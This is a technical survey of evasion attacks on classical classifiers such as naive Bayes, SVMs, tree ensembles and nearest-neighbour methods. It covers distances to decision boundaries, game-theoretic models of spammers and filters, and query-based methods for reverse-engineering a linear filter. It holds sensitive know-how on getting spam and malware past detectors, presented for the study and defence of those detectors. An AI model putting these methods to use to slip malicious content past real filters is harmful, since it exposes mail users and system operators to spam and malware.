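# Evasion attacks on linear models, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers

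## What is an evasion attack, and what do these classifiers compute?

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after a classifier has been trained, that causes the classifier to mislabel it. Researchers first studied these attacks in detail on spam filters. After a filter blocks an advertisement, the spammer can resend it with added words that are common in legitimate email but rare in spam. The filter weighs every word, so the harmless words can outweigh the suspicious ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked messages past two common types of filter by adding 150 words or fewer. When they could send test messages to the filter first, 30 words were enough.

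Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* dates the field to 2004, ten years before it drew wide attention through the discovery that tiny changes to an image can mislead a deep neural network. The early work and a continuing line of research concern simpler classifiers: naive Bayes and other linear models, support vector machines, decision trees and their ensembles, and nearest-neighbour methods. All of them learn from labelled examples, then label new inputs by a rule simple enough that one can ask exactly how far an input must move before its label changes.

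An evasion attack, like the spammer's in the example, changes only the input at test time and leaves the trained classifier as it is. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) call evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative", and illustrate poisoning with a dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends the victim messages that contain a very large vocabulary. When the filter is later trained on these messages as spam, every word in them gets a higher spam score, and the filter starts marking the victim's legitimate mail as spam. Poisoning can also help malicious inputs get through. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who pads network traffic while an anomaly detector is learning what normal traffic looks like, so that the detector misses a later flood along the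 same route.

### Scores, costs and budgets

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called its features. For an email, one feature might be 1 if the word "meeting" occurs and 0 otherwise. For a program file, one might be the size in bytes. Detection tasks have two classes, malicious (or positive, +1), which the filter should block, and benign (or negative, −1), which it should let through. The classifier computes a real-valued score g(x), where g is called the discriminant function, and labels the input malicious if the score is above 0 and benign if it is below 0. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

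An attacker needs to move an input across the classifier's decision boundary while keeping most of what made it worth sending. A spammer who replaces the whole advertisement with a harmless newsletter gets past the filter but no longer advertises anything. An adversarial cost measures how much a change gives up. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, measure it from a base instance x, the input the attacker wanted to send, and assign a weight aᵢ to each unit of change in feature i. The cost of a changed input x′ is then a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|.

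Much of the later literature uses an Lp distance as the cost. Write δ = x′ − x for the change.

- L0 counts the features that change.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ².
- L∞ is the largest single change.

These distances describe different attackers. L0 or L1 roughly fits a spammer who needs to keep the number of added words small, whereas L∞ fits an attacker who can change every measurement a little but none of them by much. Any Lp distance also assumes that the features share a common scale. A change of 1 means very different things for income in dollars and age in years, so experimenters usually rescale the features first, and a reported distance can be interpreted only together with that scaling.

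The minimal adversarial cost of an input is the lowest cost of changing it so that the classifier assigns it a different class. When the cost is a distance, this minimum is also called the input's robustness radius. An attack budget ε is the largest change that an experimenter allows the attacker, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within that budget. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a closely related curve, accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may lose the most accuracy under one.

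Robust accuracy is hard to measure because an attack program can miss evading inputs that exist. Counting the messages on which the attack fails therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Verification, which proves that no change within the budget flips the classifier's decision on a given input, gives a lower limit. An exact method removes the gap between the two limits by computing the robustness radius itself.

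Results also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can search for the smallest change that evades it, and defenders use this case to estimate the worst that can happen. An attacker without the parameters may still be able to make membership queries, each submitting one input and returning only its label. The attacker can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and hope that an input that evades the surrogate also evades the target.

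### How each family reaches a label

Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature value occurs in each class and multiplies the estimates together, on the "naive" assumption that features are independent once the class is known. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. As Lowd and Meek write it for spam, the score is

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)].

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Its presence contributes ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ −1.61 and its absence ln(0.98/0.90) ≈ +0.09, so adding the word to a message lowers the score by about 1.69 whatever else the message contains. Each word thus has a fixed weight. The whole filter reduces to g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and b is a constant that absorbs the threshold. The boundary is a hyperplane: a straight line for two features, a flat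 plane for three. (The reduction holds for word features like these; naive Bayes with bell-curve estimates for continuous features can have a curved boundary.)

Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek test under the name "maximum entropy filter", has the same weights-and-threshold form. In training, naive Bayes models how messages of each class are generated, whereas logistic regression chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable given the messages. Its output probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), which equals one half exactly where g(x) = 0, so its boundary is again a hyperplane.

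A linear support vector machine (SVM) also computes w·x + b. Training finds the hyperplane that separates the two classes in the training data with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. Real data seldom separate cleanly. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to let some points violate the margin and add a penalty for each violation. A parameter C sets how heavy the penalty is.

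The kernel SVM replaces the flat boundary with a curved one. Its score is g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, where the xᵢ are training points with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the kernel k measures how similar each xᵢ is to the new input x. Only training points that lie on the margin or violate it get a nonzero weight αᵢ. The kernel computes an inner product in another, often much higher-dimensional space. The boundary is a hyperplane in that space, but in the original space it can bend and even enclose separate groups of training points.

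A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each inner node and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label or a value. The inputs that reach the same leaf fill a leaf box, an axis-aligned region such as "x₁ at most 0.5 and x₃ between 2 and 7". The decision boundary is therefore made of flat faces, each at right angles to a feature axis. The score is constant within each box, so it has no slope for an attacker to follow.

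A tree ensemble combines many such trees. In a random forest each tree votes, and g(x) can be the share of trees that vote malicious minus one half. *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis*, a 2026 comparison of malware detectors, uses a random forest of 100 trees. It also describes gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The boosted score is the sum of the values of the leaves that the input reaches, one in each tree. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations. An ensemble's score is still constant on axis-aligned boxes, but each box is now an overlap of leaf boxes from different trees, and the number of boxes can become very large as trees are added.

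*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) notes that boosted trees are invariant to monotone rescaling, so a column of incomes and a column of their logarithms lead to the same splits. Lp distances, however, depend on scale, so the same tree, making the same decisions, can have a large robustness radius in one set of units and a small one in another.

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training points instead of fitting weights. To label a new input, it finds the k closest training points and takes their majority label. With k = 1 and straight-line distance, each training point has a cell of inputs that are closer to it than to any other training point. The decision boundary is made up of the walls between cells of opposite class. Each wall is part of the hyperplane halfway between two training points, so the boundary is jagged and closely follows the training data, including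 any mislabelled points.

### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear score the minimal adversarial cost has a closed formula. Adding a change δ to x moves the score from g(x) to g(x) + w·δ, so the changed input reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

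Here ‖δ‖_p is the Lp length of the change and ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. Since |w·δ| has to equal |g(x)|, no change shorter than |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q can reach the boundary. A change of exactly that length does exist, because for every p one can choose δ so that the inequality becomes an equality. The smallest Lp change that reaches the boundary is therefore

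|g(x)| / ‖w‖_q,

and any further step in the same direction, however small, carries the input across.

With w = (3, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and x = (1, 0, 2), the score is 3 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the classifier labels the input malicious.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Input on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight: 3 | 3/3 = 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| L2 | √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 3.20 | 3/3.20 ≈ 0.94 | (0.12, 0.29, 1.85) |
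| L∞ | sum of absolute weights: 4.5 | 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67 | (0.33, 0.67, 1.33) |

The L1 attack changes only the first feature, which has the largest weight, because a unit of change there lowers the score most. The L∞ attack changes all three features by 0.67, each in the direction that lowers the score, because the L∞ norm counts only the largest change and so doesn't increase when the second and third features change by the same amount as the first. The L2 attack moves the input straight towards the boundary, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. This input would count towards robust accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.5 but not 0.7.

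If the L1 distance multiplies the change in each feature i by a factor aᵢ, the attacker changes the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ. For example, if the factor were 4 for the first feature and 1 for each of the other two, the smallest evasion would raise the second feature by 3, a weighted distance of 3. Lowering the first feature by 1 would give a weighted distance of 4.

The number of features also affects the distance to the boundary. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is again 3. The L1 distance to the boundary is 300 and the L2 distance is 3, but the L∞ distance is only 0.03. An attacker who can change every feature slightly therefore reaches the boundary easily, unless the total change across all features is limited.

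The formula assumes that features can take any value. In practice, a word cannot occur 0.29 times, and a spammer can add words more easily than remove the ones that carry the advertisement. Such restrictions only reduce the attacker's options, so the smallest change that evades the classifier is never smaller than the formula's value and may be much larger. No equally simple formula exists for curved boundaries or the boxes of a tree ensemble.

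### Where these models are still in use

Tree ensembles are still the main method for classifying tables of mixed records, such as transactions, loan applications or measurements of files. Kong and colleagues at Google Research (2026) write that supervised learning on such data "relies primarily on tree ensembles", even as they introduce a competitor, TabFM. It is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that reads a labelled table as context and predicts new rows without training on that table. Models of this kind now lead the public rankings. On the 38 classification datasets of the TabArena benchmark, TabFM reaches a rating of 1,769, on a scale that sets an untuned random forest at 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), who present another such model in *TabAbax*, still call boosted trees "highly competitive" across diverse problems.

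Which model performs best depends on the data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and finds that open-source foundation models lead on small tables with random train-test splits. Tree-based and conventional deep models dominate on large tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from customers or hospitals absent from the training data. None of the 11 is a support vector machine or a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a fair sign that neither is still a leading method for tables.

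Trees also remain in use because they are fast. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, say a fraud scorer has 2 milliseconds to answer. In their measurements, CatBoost needs 1.2 milliseconds on one processor core, while the foundation models they tested need between 151 and 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) describes both LightGBM and logistic regression as widely used for credit scoring.

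*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a malware-detection benchmark of more than 3.2 million files and 14 baseline classifiers, all LightGBM models. Its detector catches 94.48% of malicious test files when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of benign ones. The benchmark also sets aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first, and the LightGBM models also detect these poorly. These files show that malware evades detectors in practice, but not that anyone computed the smallest change needed to evade a particular model.

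Mail filters still learn from word counts. SpamAssassin and Rspamd both include a Bayesian classifier, and Rspamd's counts short combinations of words as well as single words. Both classifiers combine the evidence with a chi-square calculation, so their final scores are not strictly weighted sums and the dual-norm formula does not apply to them exactly.

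## What happens when a spam filter and a spammer each anticipate the other?

Spammers change their messages in response to a filter, so the spam that reaches it differs from the spam in its training data. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game between two players. Classifier chooses a rule C that labels every message. Adversary chooses a rule A that turns a spam message x into a disguised message A(x) and leaves legitimate mail as it is. Each player maximises an expected utility:

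Classifier: Σ P(x, y) · [u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The sums run over all messages x and their true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each pair before the spammer disguises any messages. u_C and u_A are what the filter's owner and the spammer gain or lose when a message of class y receives a particular label. V(x) is the cost of measuring the features, which is close to zero for email. W(x, A(x)) is the adversarial cost, the sum of the costs of the individual changes. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for a delivered spam message and lost 1 for each added word, so adding more than 20 words always left the spammer with a net loss. The filter's owner gained 1 for a correct label and lost 1 for a missed spam message. The owner lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the run.

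Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if the spammer's penalty for each disguise is either one unit or infinite, but finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message. In general the search is infeasible, since even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2^1024 ways of labelling them. Equilibrium strategies also assume an opponent who plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues thought highly unrealistic for spammers. They therefore mainly studied a game of one move each, in which the spammer finds the best disguise against an ordinary naive Bayes filter and the filter's designer then finds the best reply to that disguise.

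### The cheapest disguise

With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, blocking is the better choice only if the odds that a message is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1. Write gap(x) for the amount by which the log-odds of message x exceed the logarithm of that threshold, which is the score g(x) of naive Bayes. Changing feature i to a new value v lowers the log-odds by some gain Gᵢᵥ and costs Wᵢᵥ. Let dᵢᵥ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise then solves

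minimise Σ Wᵢᵥ dᵢᵥ, subject to Σ Gᵢᵥ dᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x),

with at most one new value per feature. This is an integer linear program, because each dᵢᵥ must be 0 or 1. The spammer sends the disguise if it costs less than a delivered message earns, and otherwise sends the original.

Choosing changes by their ratio of weight to cost is optimal for a weighted L1 distance, but it can miss the lowest-cost set of changes when each change is all or nothing. Suppose the spammer must close a gap of 5 and has three changes available: A gains 4 at a cost of 3, B gains 3 at a cost of 2, and C gains 2 at a cost of 2. B has the best ratio and A the next best, so choosing by ratio selects both, for a total cost of 5. B and C together also close the gap, at a total cost of 4.

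Dalvi and colleagues show that the spammer's problem is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In the knapsack problem, one has to choose whole items under a limit on their total weight. The spammer's problem becomes easy when all changes cost the same, because the spammer can then pick the words with the largest gains first.

Dynamic programming gets round the hardness by rounding the log-odds to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the least cost of lowering the log-odds by at least w units using only the first i features. It is 0 if w is 0 or less, and infinite if w is positive and no features remain. Otherwise

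F(i, w) = minimum over v of [F(i − 1, w − Gᵢᵥ) + Wᵢᵥ],

where leaving the feature alone counts as one of the options, with gain 0 and cost 0. For the three changes above, the table fills up as follows.

| Changes available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | ∞ |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last entry compares two options. Without C, a reduction of 5 costs 5. With C, the first 2 units cost 2 and the remaining 3 cost another 2, as shown in the row above, for a total of 4. The running time grows with the gap in units multiplied by the total number of feature values, so finer rounding gives a more precise answer but takes longer.

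### The filter's reply

The disguise leaves legitimate mail unchanged, so the designer has to correct only one quantity, the probability that a spam message looks like the message x′ that has arrived. Dalvi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′.

The message x′ could be the spammer's original only if the spammer had no reason to change it, either because plain naive Bayes would let it through or because no disguise would be worth making.

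Trying every possible original would take far too long, but two properties of cheapest disguises shorten the search. First, every change in such a disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them pushes the message back above the threshold. Second, a partly undone disguise is a message whose cheapest disguise is also x′. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and add up the probabilities of the results. This gives a lower bound on the contribution of disguised messages, which the authors found worked well in practice.

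They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the numbers of spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10.

| Disguise | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, each at the same cost | 481 | 93 |
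| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms in place of existing words | 408 | 164 |

Added words got every spam message past the plain naive Bayes filter, while the aware filter missed about as many as the plain filter had missed without an attack. In the two word-adding scenarios, the aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the plain filter blocked two.

However, the designers had given the aware filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, and the simulated spammer assumed that the filter was an ordinary one. These conditions matter because, under the formula for P_A, the filter finds no disguised originals if the spammer lowers a message's score so far that undoing any single change would not bring it back above the threshold. The filter then lets the message through, as plain naive Bayes would.

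Undisguised spam would also get past the aware filter. When plain naive Bayes would block a message and the spammer has a worthwhile way to disguise it, the formula gives that message zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. In the word-adding scenario, all 387 spam messages that the plain filter caught had a worthwhile disguise, so the aware filter would have let them through undisguised. The same reasoning explains why the aware filter blocked fewer legitimate messages.

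Dalvi and colleagues also let the players play more rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and computed the disguise that would fool that model with the least effort. The designer then replied as before. The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values.

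The added words caused the oscillation. Once spammers add a set of harmless words, those words become common in spam, and the next model stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. When the spammers switch to other words, the first set disappears from spam, so the following model treats those words as harmless again and the spammers return to them. Each model was trained only on the latest round's messages, so it had no record of the words added in earlier rounds.

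### When one player commits first

A Stackelberg game avoids the endless exchange by fixing the order of moves. A leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton make the spammer the leader. The spammer chooses a transformation of the spam distribution, and the filter's designer observes it and builds the classifier with the lowest expected loss from errors. A spammer who foresees this response picks the transformation that gives the highest payoff once the filter has adapted.

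They searched for the equilibrium by simulated annealing, a randomised search, in a simulation with six features and bell-curve distributions. With both kinds of error weighted equally, a spammer who changed nothing earned 0.19, on a scale where an undetected, unaltered message earns 1. When the spammer could alter messages without penalty, this rose to 0.50. When alterations reduced the profit, the best transformation found earned only 0.20, even at the lowest rate of reduction tested. They concluded that filters should rely on features that are hard to fake, such as the sender's network address. The search covered only a limited set of linear transformations, so a better one may exist.

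In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) reverse the order of moves, so that the learner commits to weights w and the spammer responds to the finished filter. They argue that a real spammer does not announce future spam before the designer trains the filter. The learner has to choose w to minimise the filter's loss on the messages that would minimise the spammer's own loss given w. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, and such problems are NP-hard even when their objectives and constraints are all linear.

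Brückner and Scheffer make the game manageable by letting features take any real value and penalising the spammer for the squared distance moved. In the simplest case, the sender chooses a change δ to minimise the new score w·(x + δ) plus a penalty of (ρ/2)‖δ‖². The best change is δ = −w/ρ, which lowers every score by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. A support vector machine normally requires spam to score at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1, with a penalty for violations. A learner who expects the shift instead requires spam to score at least 1 + κ before any change, and legitimate mail at most −(1 − κ). The game therefore reduces to a support vector machine with uneven margins, which approach the usual even ones as ρ becomes very large.

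The test used four email collections and no simulated spammer. Each filter was trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection, then tested on the later mail in date order. The measure of performance was the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that is flagged. In significance tests across 80 periods, a version of the game with a logistic loss beat an ordinary support vector machine 69 times and lost 6. Against logistic regression, it won 57 times and lost 5.

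This is better evidence than a simulated attack designed to fit the defence, because the later spam came from real senders. But mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters, and the test cannot separate those changes from evasion. The game-based filters had little advantage on the one collection that covered only a few months, and their lead shrank as the training sets grew.

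### Simultaneous moves and a unique equilibrium

Spammers rarely see a finished filter in full. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, therefore have both players choose at the same time, each knowing the other's cost function but not the other's move. Playing a Nash equilibrium strategy then makes sense only if the opponent is rational and the game has only one equilibrium. If the players choose strategies from different equilibria, both can do arbitrarily badly.

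At least one equilibrium exists if both players' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties for large weights and large changes are strongly convex, and their possible moves form closed, bounded, convex sets. To guarantee that there is only one, the authors add further conditions. The two loss functions must have the same curvature, and the penalties must be large enough in combination. For logistic regression with all messages weighted equally, it suffices that

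ρ_learner · ρ_spammer ≥ 1,

where ρ_learner penalises large weights and ρ_spammer penalises changes to messages. If spammers can change their messages cheaply, the learner has to keep the weights small. The paper corrects an earlier theorem by Brückner and Scheffer, in whose proof Kanzow had found a flaw. In experiments every run still reached the same equilibrium when the product fell short of the bound by a factor of up to 4. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

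A filter trained to anticipate an attack performs worse when no attack comes. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression reached an F-measure of 0.957 when senders changed nothing, and the equilibrium version reached 0.924. When senders made their equilibrium changes, the ordinary model fell to 0.912, while the equilibrium version scored 0.925. On a mailing-list collection, the equilibrium version scored only 0.003 lower than the ordinary model without an attack and 0.018 higher with one.

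### Choosing a filter at random

An attacker can tailor spam to evade a fixed filter, so a defender might switch unpredictably between several. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) analyses a defender who has two classifiers and uses the first with probability p on each input. The two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. An input prepared to evade the first classifier always succeeds when the defender uses that one, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the other. The chance of success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)Δ for an attack on the first classifier and 1 − pΔ for an attack on the second. The attacker chooses whichever attack is more likely to succeed, and the defender minimises its chance of success by setting p = 1/2, however accurate each classifier is.

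Choosing at random between two classifiers can bring the defender little benefit. If each is chosen with probability p = 1/2, a targeted attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still works at least 95% of the time. An attacker who can find an input that both classifiers mislabel always succeeds. Against indiscriminate attacks, which alter many inputs without picking a particular one, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender usually does best to use the more accurate classifier alone.

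*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, starts from every possible classifier and derives which ones a defender needs. The attacker chooses among finitely many attack patterns, each with its own reward, and incurs a fixed penalty if detected. The defender gains from detection and loses from false alarms. At equilibrium, the defender needs only classifiers that flag the patterns whose reward exceeds some threshold. With 20 patterns, this reduces more than a million classifiers to 21.

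The defender usually has to choose the threshold at random, because an attacker who knew it could choose the best pattern just below it. The probabilities must make the attacker indifferent among the patterns in use, so each of these must have the same value of R(v) − c_d · π(v), where R(v) is the attacker's reward, c_d is the penalty for being detected, and π(v) is the probability of detection. If one pattern earns 2 more than another and the penalty is 10, the defender must detect it with a probability 0.2 higher. The attacker copies the frequencies of normal behaviour, but only among the patterns with high rewards. If the attacker used one of these more often, the defender would gain by always flagging it.

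### Retraining on disguised messages

Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, approach the game through repeated training, which works with any learning algorithm. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each original malicious example, compute how the attacker would change it to evade this classifier.
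3. Add the changed examples to the data, still labelled malicious, and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

This resembles the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, except that the learner keeps the disguises from all earlier rounds. If a spammer returns to an old set of harmless words, the training data already contains examples of that disguise. If only finitely many inputs are possible, the procedure must stop eventually. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

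When the procedure stops, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any classifier of the same kind could achieve against this attacker on the training data. Step 2 has produced nothing new, so the data already contain the attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss therefore includes the loss under attack, plus a non-negative loss on older disguises, which can make the bound loose. The bound fails if real attackers find better disguises than step 2 produces, or if the learner replaces the original examples instead of adding to them.

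The 2018 paper also directly solves a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader. It uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works for linear classifiers on yes-or-no features. To keep the program manageable, the method groups the malicious examples into 100 clusters and adds possible attacks only as they become relevant. Even so, it can handle only dozens of features, while retraining can handle thousands and performs nearly as well. In the comparison, the MILP method clearly outperformed both of the Brückner and Scheffer filters against the attacker it was designed to resist, who sought the evasion that took the least effort, up to a fixed limit.

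### What the players have to know

Each formulation gives both sides information that they would seldom have in practice.

| Game | Order of moves | What the attacker knows | What the defender knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Attacker, then filter | The original filter and all utilities | The attacker's costs and strategy |
| Kantarcioglu and colleagues | Attacker, then filter | The defender's error costs | The change the attacker has made |
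| Brückner and Scheffer | Filter, then attacker | The finished filter | The attacker's cost function |
| Brückner and colleagues | Simultaneous | Both cost functions | Both cost functions |
| Vorobeychik and Li | Filter, then attacker | Unlimited examples of the filter's output | How the attacker chooses a target |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | Simultaneous | All payoffs and normal behaviour | All payoffs and normal behaviour |
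| Li and Vorobeychik | Filter, then attacker | The finished filter, with its scores | How the attacker responds to any filter |

An attacker who lacks this information would have to learn about the filter by sending it queries. It is harder for the defender to learn the attacker's costs, because they leave few traces in the data. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_spammer from recent mail held out of training. Its value hardly affected accuracy on that mail but mattered for later mail, so they had to set it by hand. Training against the worst change within a budget does not require a full cost function, but it assumes the spammer wants only to harm the filter. Retraining may work better when the defender's assumptions about the attacker are wrong. Li and Vorobeychik found it considerably robust in tests where the attacker behaved differently from the one assumed in training.

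Another objection is that these games do not fit the changes attackers can really make. Li and Vorobeychik point out that spam filters and malware detectors often use yes-or-no features, whereas the games of Brückner and his colleagues need continuous ones. Brückner and his colleagues concede that treating word features as continuous makes the filter more defensive than it should be. Squared distance also penalises removing a word from the sales pitch as much as adding a harmless one. At equilibrium on the provider's mail, the sender in their logistic-regression game adds about 22 words to each spam message and deletes about 31, and nothing in the penalty ensures that the remaining text still advertises anything.

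It takes a spammer almost no effort to replace a word with a synonym, but an Lp distance counts this as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik therefore define a cost function that lets features with the same meaning stand in for one another, and find that such substitutions sharply raise the error of standard classifiers.

The payoffs in these models can be as unrealistic as the costs. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps the reward even after being detected, which fits a malicious app that earns money before an app store removes it. They acknowledge that this assumption does not fit email, where a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

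## How many queries does it take to evade a classifier that returns only a label?

A real spammer may have only an email account behind the filter, but can send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many such membership queries an attacker needs.

In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious, one that it labels benign, and a cost function. The attacker tries to find a benign-labelled input whose cost is at most k times the minimum for any benign-labelled input. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE k-learnable", short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, if some algorithm always achieves this with a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of features and the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. The definition does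 not limit computing time or require the attacker to learn the whole decision boundary.

A spammer can easily supply the benign starting input, since almost any ordinary email will do. But when one class is rare, finding a first example of it can take many queries. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers a learner that can ask only for the labels of randomly drawn examples. If a linear classifier puts a share p of them in the rarer class, a learner that makes fewer than about 1/(2p) queries may well find no example of that class. For p = 0.1%, that is about 500 queries.

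Some classifiers defeat every attacker of this kind. Suppose a filter on n yes-or-no features lets through exactly two messages, and the attacker knows only the one that suits their purpose less well. The filter labels every other message "malicious", so the attacker has to guess, and finding the better message can take almost 2ⁿ queries. A filter is much easier to evade if it blocks a message only when the message meets every condition on a fixed list, such as containing one word and lacking another. The attacker can work out the list in n queries by flipping each feature of a blocked message in turn and noting which flips let it through.

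### Learning the weights of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attack works as follows.

1. Start from the malicious input and change one feature at a time to its value in the benign input. At some point the label changes. The inputs just before and after differ in a single feature f, and together they reveal the sign of its weight. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness.
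2. Use binary search on f to find a benign input almost exactly on the boundary, then move one more unit of f away from the boundary.
3. From there, change each other feature until the label flips. If this takes t units, the feature's weight is 1/t times that of f. If even a very large change in either direction has no effect, treat the weight as zero.
4. Return to the input the attacker wants to send. Change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the label flips.

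In the earlier example, the classifier has w = (3, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The attacker wants to send (1, 0, 2) and knows that (−1, 0, 2) is benign. These inputs differ only in the first feature, so they form a sign witness. Binary search between them finds the boundary at (0, 0, 2), one unit from (−1, 0, 2). Starting again from (−1, 0, 2), the label flips once the second feature falls by 3 or the third rises by 6. Each weight is inversely proportional to the change its feature needs to reach the boundary, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : −1/3 : 1/6, or 3 : −1 : 0.5. If a unit change counts equally in every feature, the attacker does best by lowering the first feature of (1, 0, 2) by 1, which reaches the boundary with the minimum total change given by the dual-norm formula.

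Each search needs only a few queries, because the attacker can double the step until the label flips and then keep halving the remaining interval. For any weighted L1 cost, the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimal cost with polynomially many queries.

### Words that are either present or absent

These searches fail when the features are yes-or-no, because a word cannot be partly present. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given feature can ever affect the label. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. The numbers become the weights of a filter's words, the target becomes its threshold, and one extra word gets a weight of 0.5. The extra word affects the label only if other words can bring the score exactly to the threshold. If the other weights are 3, 5 and 9, the extra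 word can matter when the threshold is 12, because 3 + 9 = 12, but not when it is 11, because no combination of the weights adds up to 11.

An attacker can evade the classifier without this knowledge. If every change counts equally, the following procedure finds a message that evades it with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

1. Start from the known benign message and list its differences from the message the spammer wants to send.
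2. Undo each difference in turn, keeping the result whenever the message still gets through.
3. Try to replace each pair of remaining differences with one new change, again keeping any result that gets through.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither helps.

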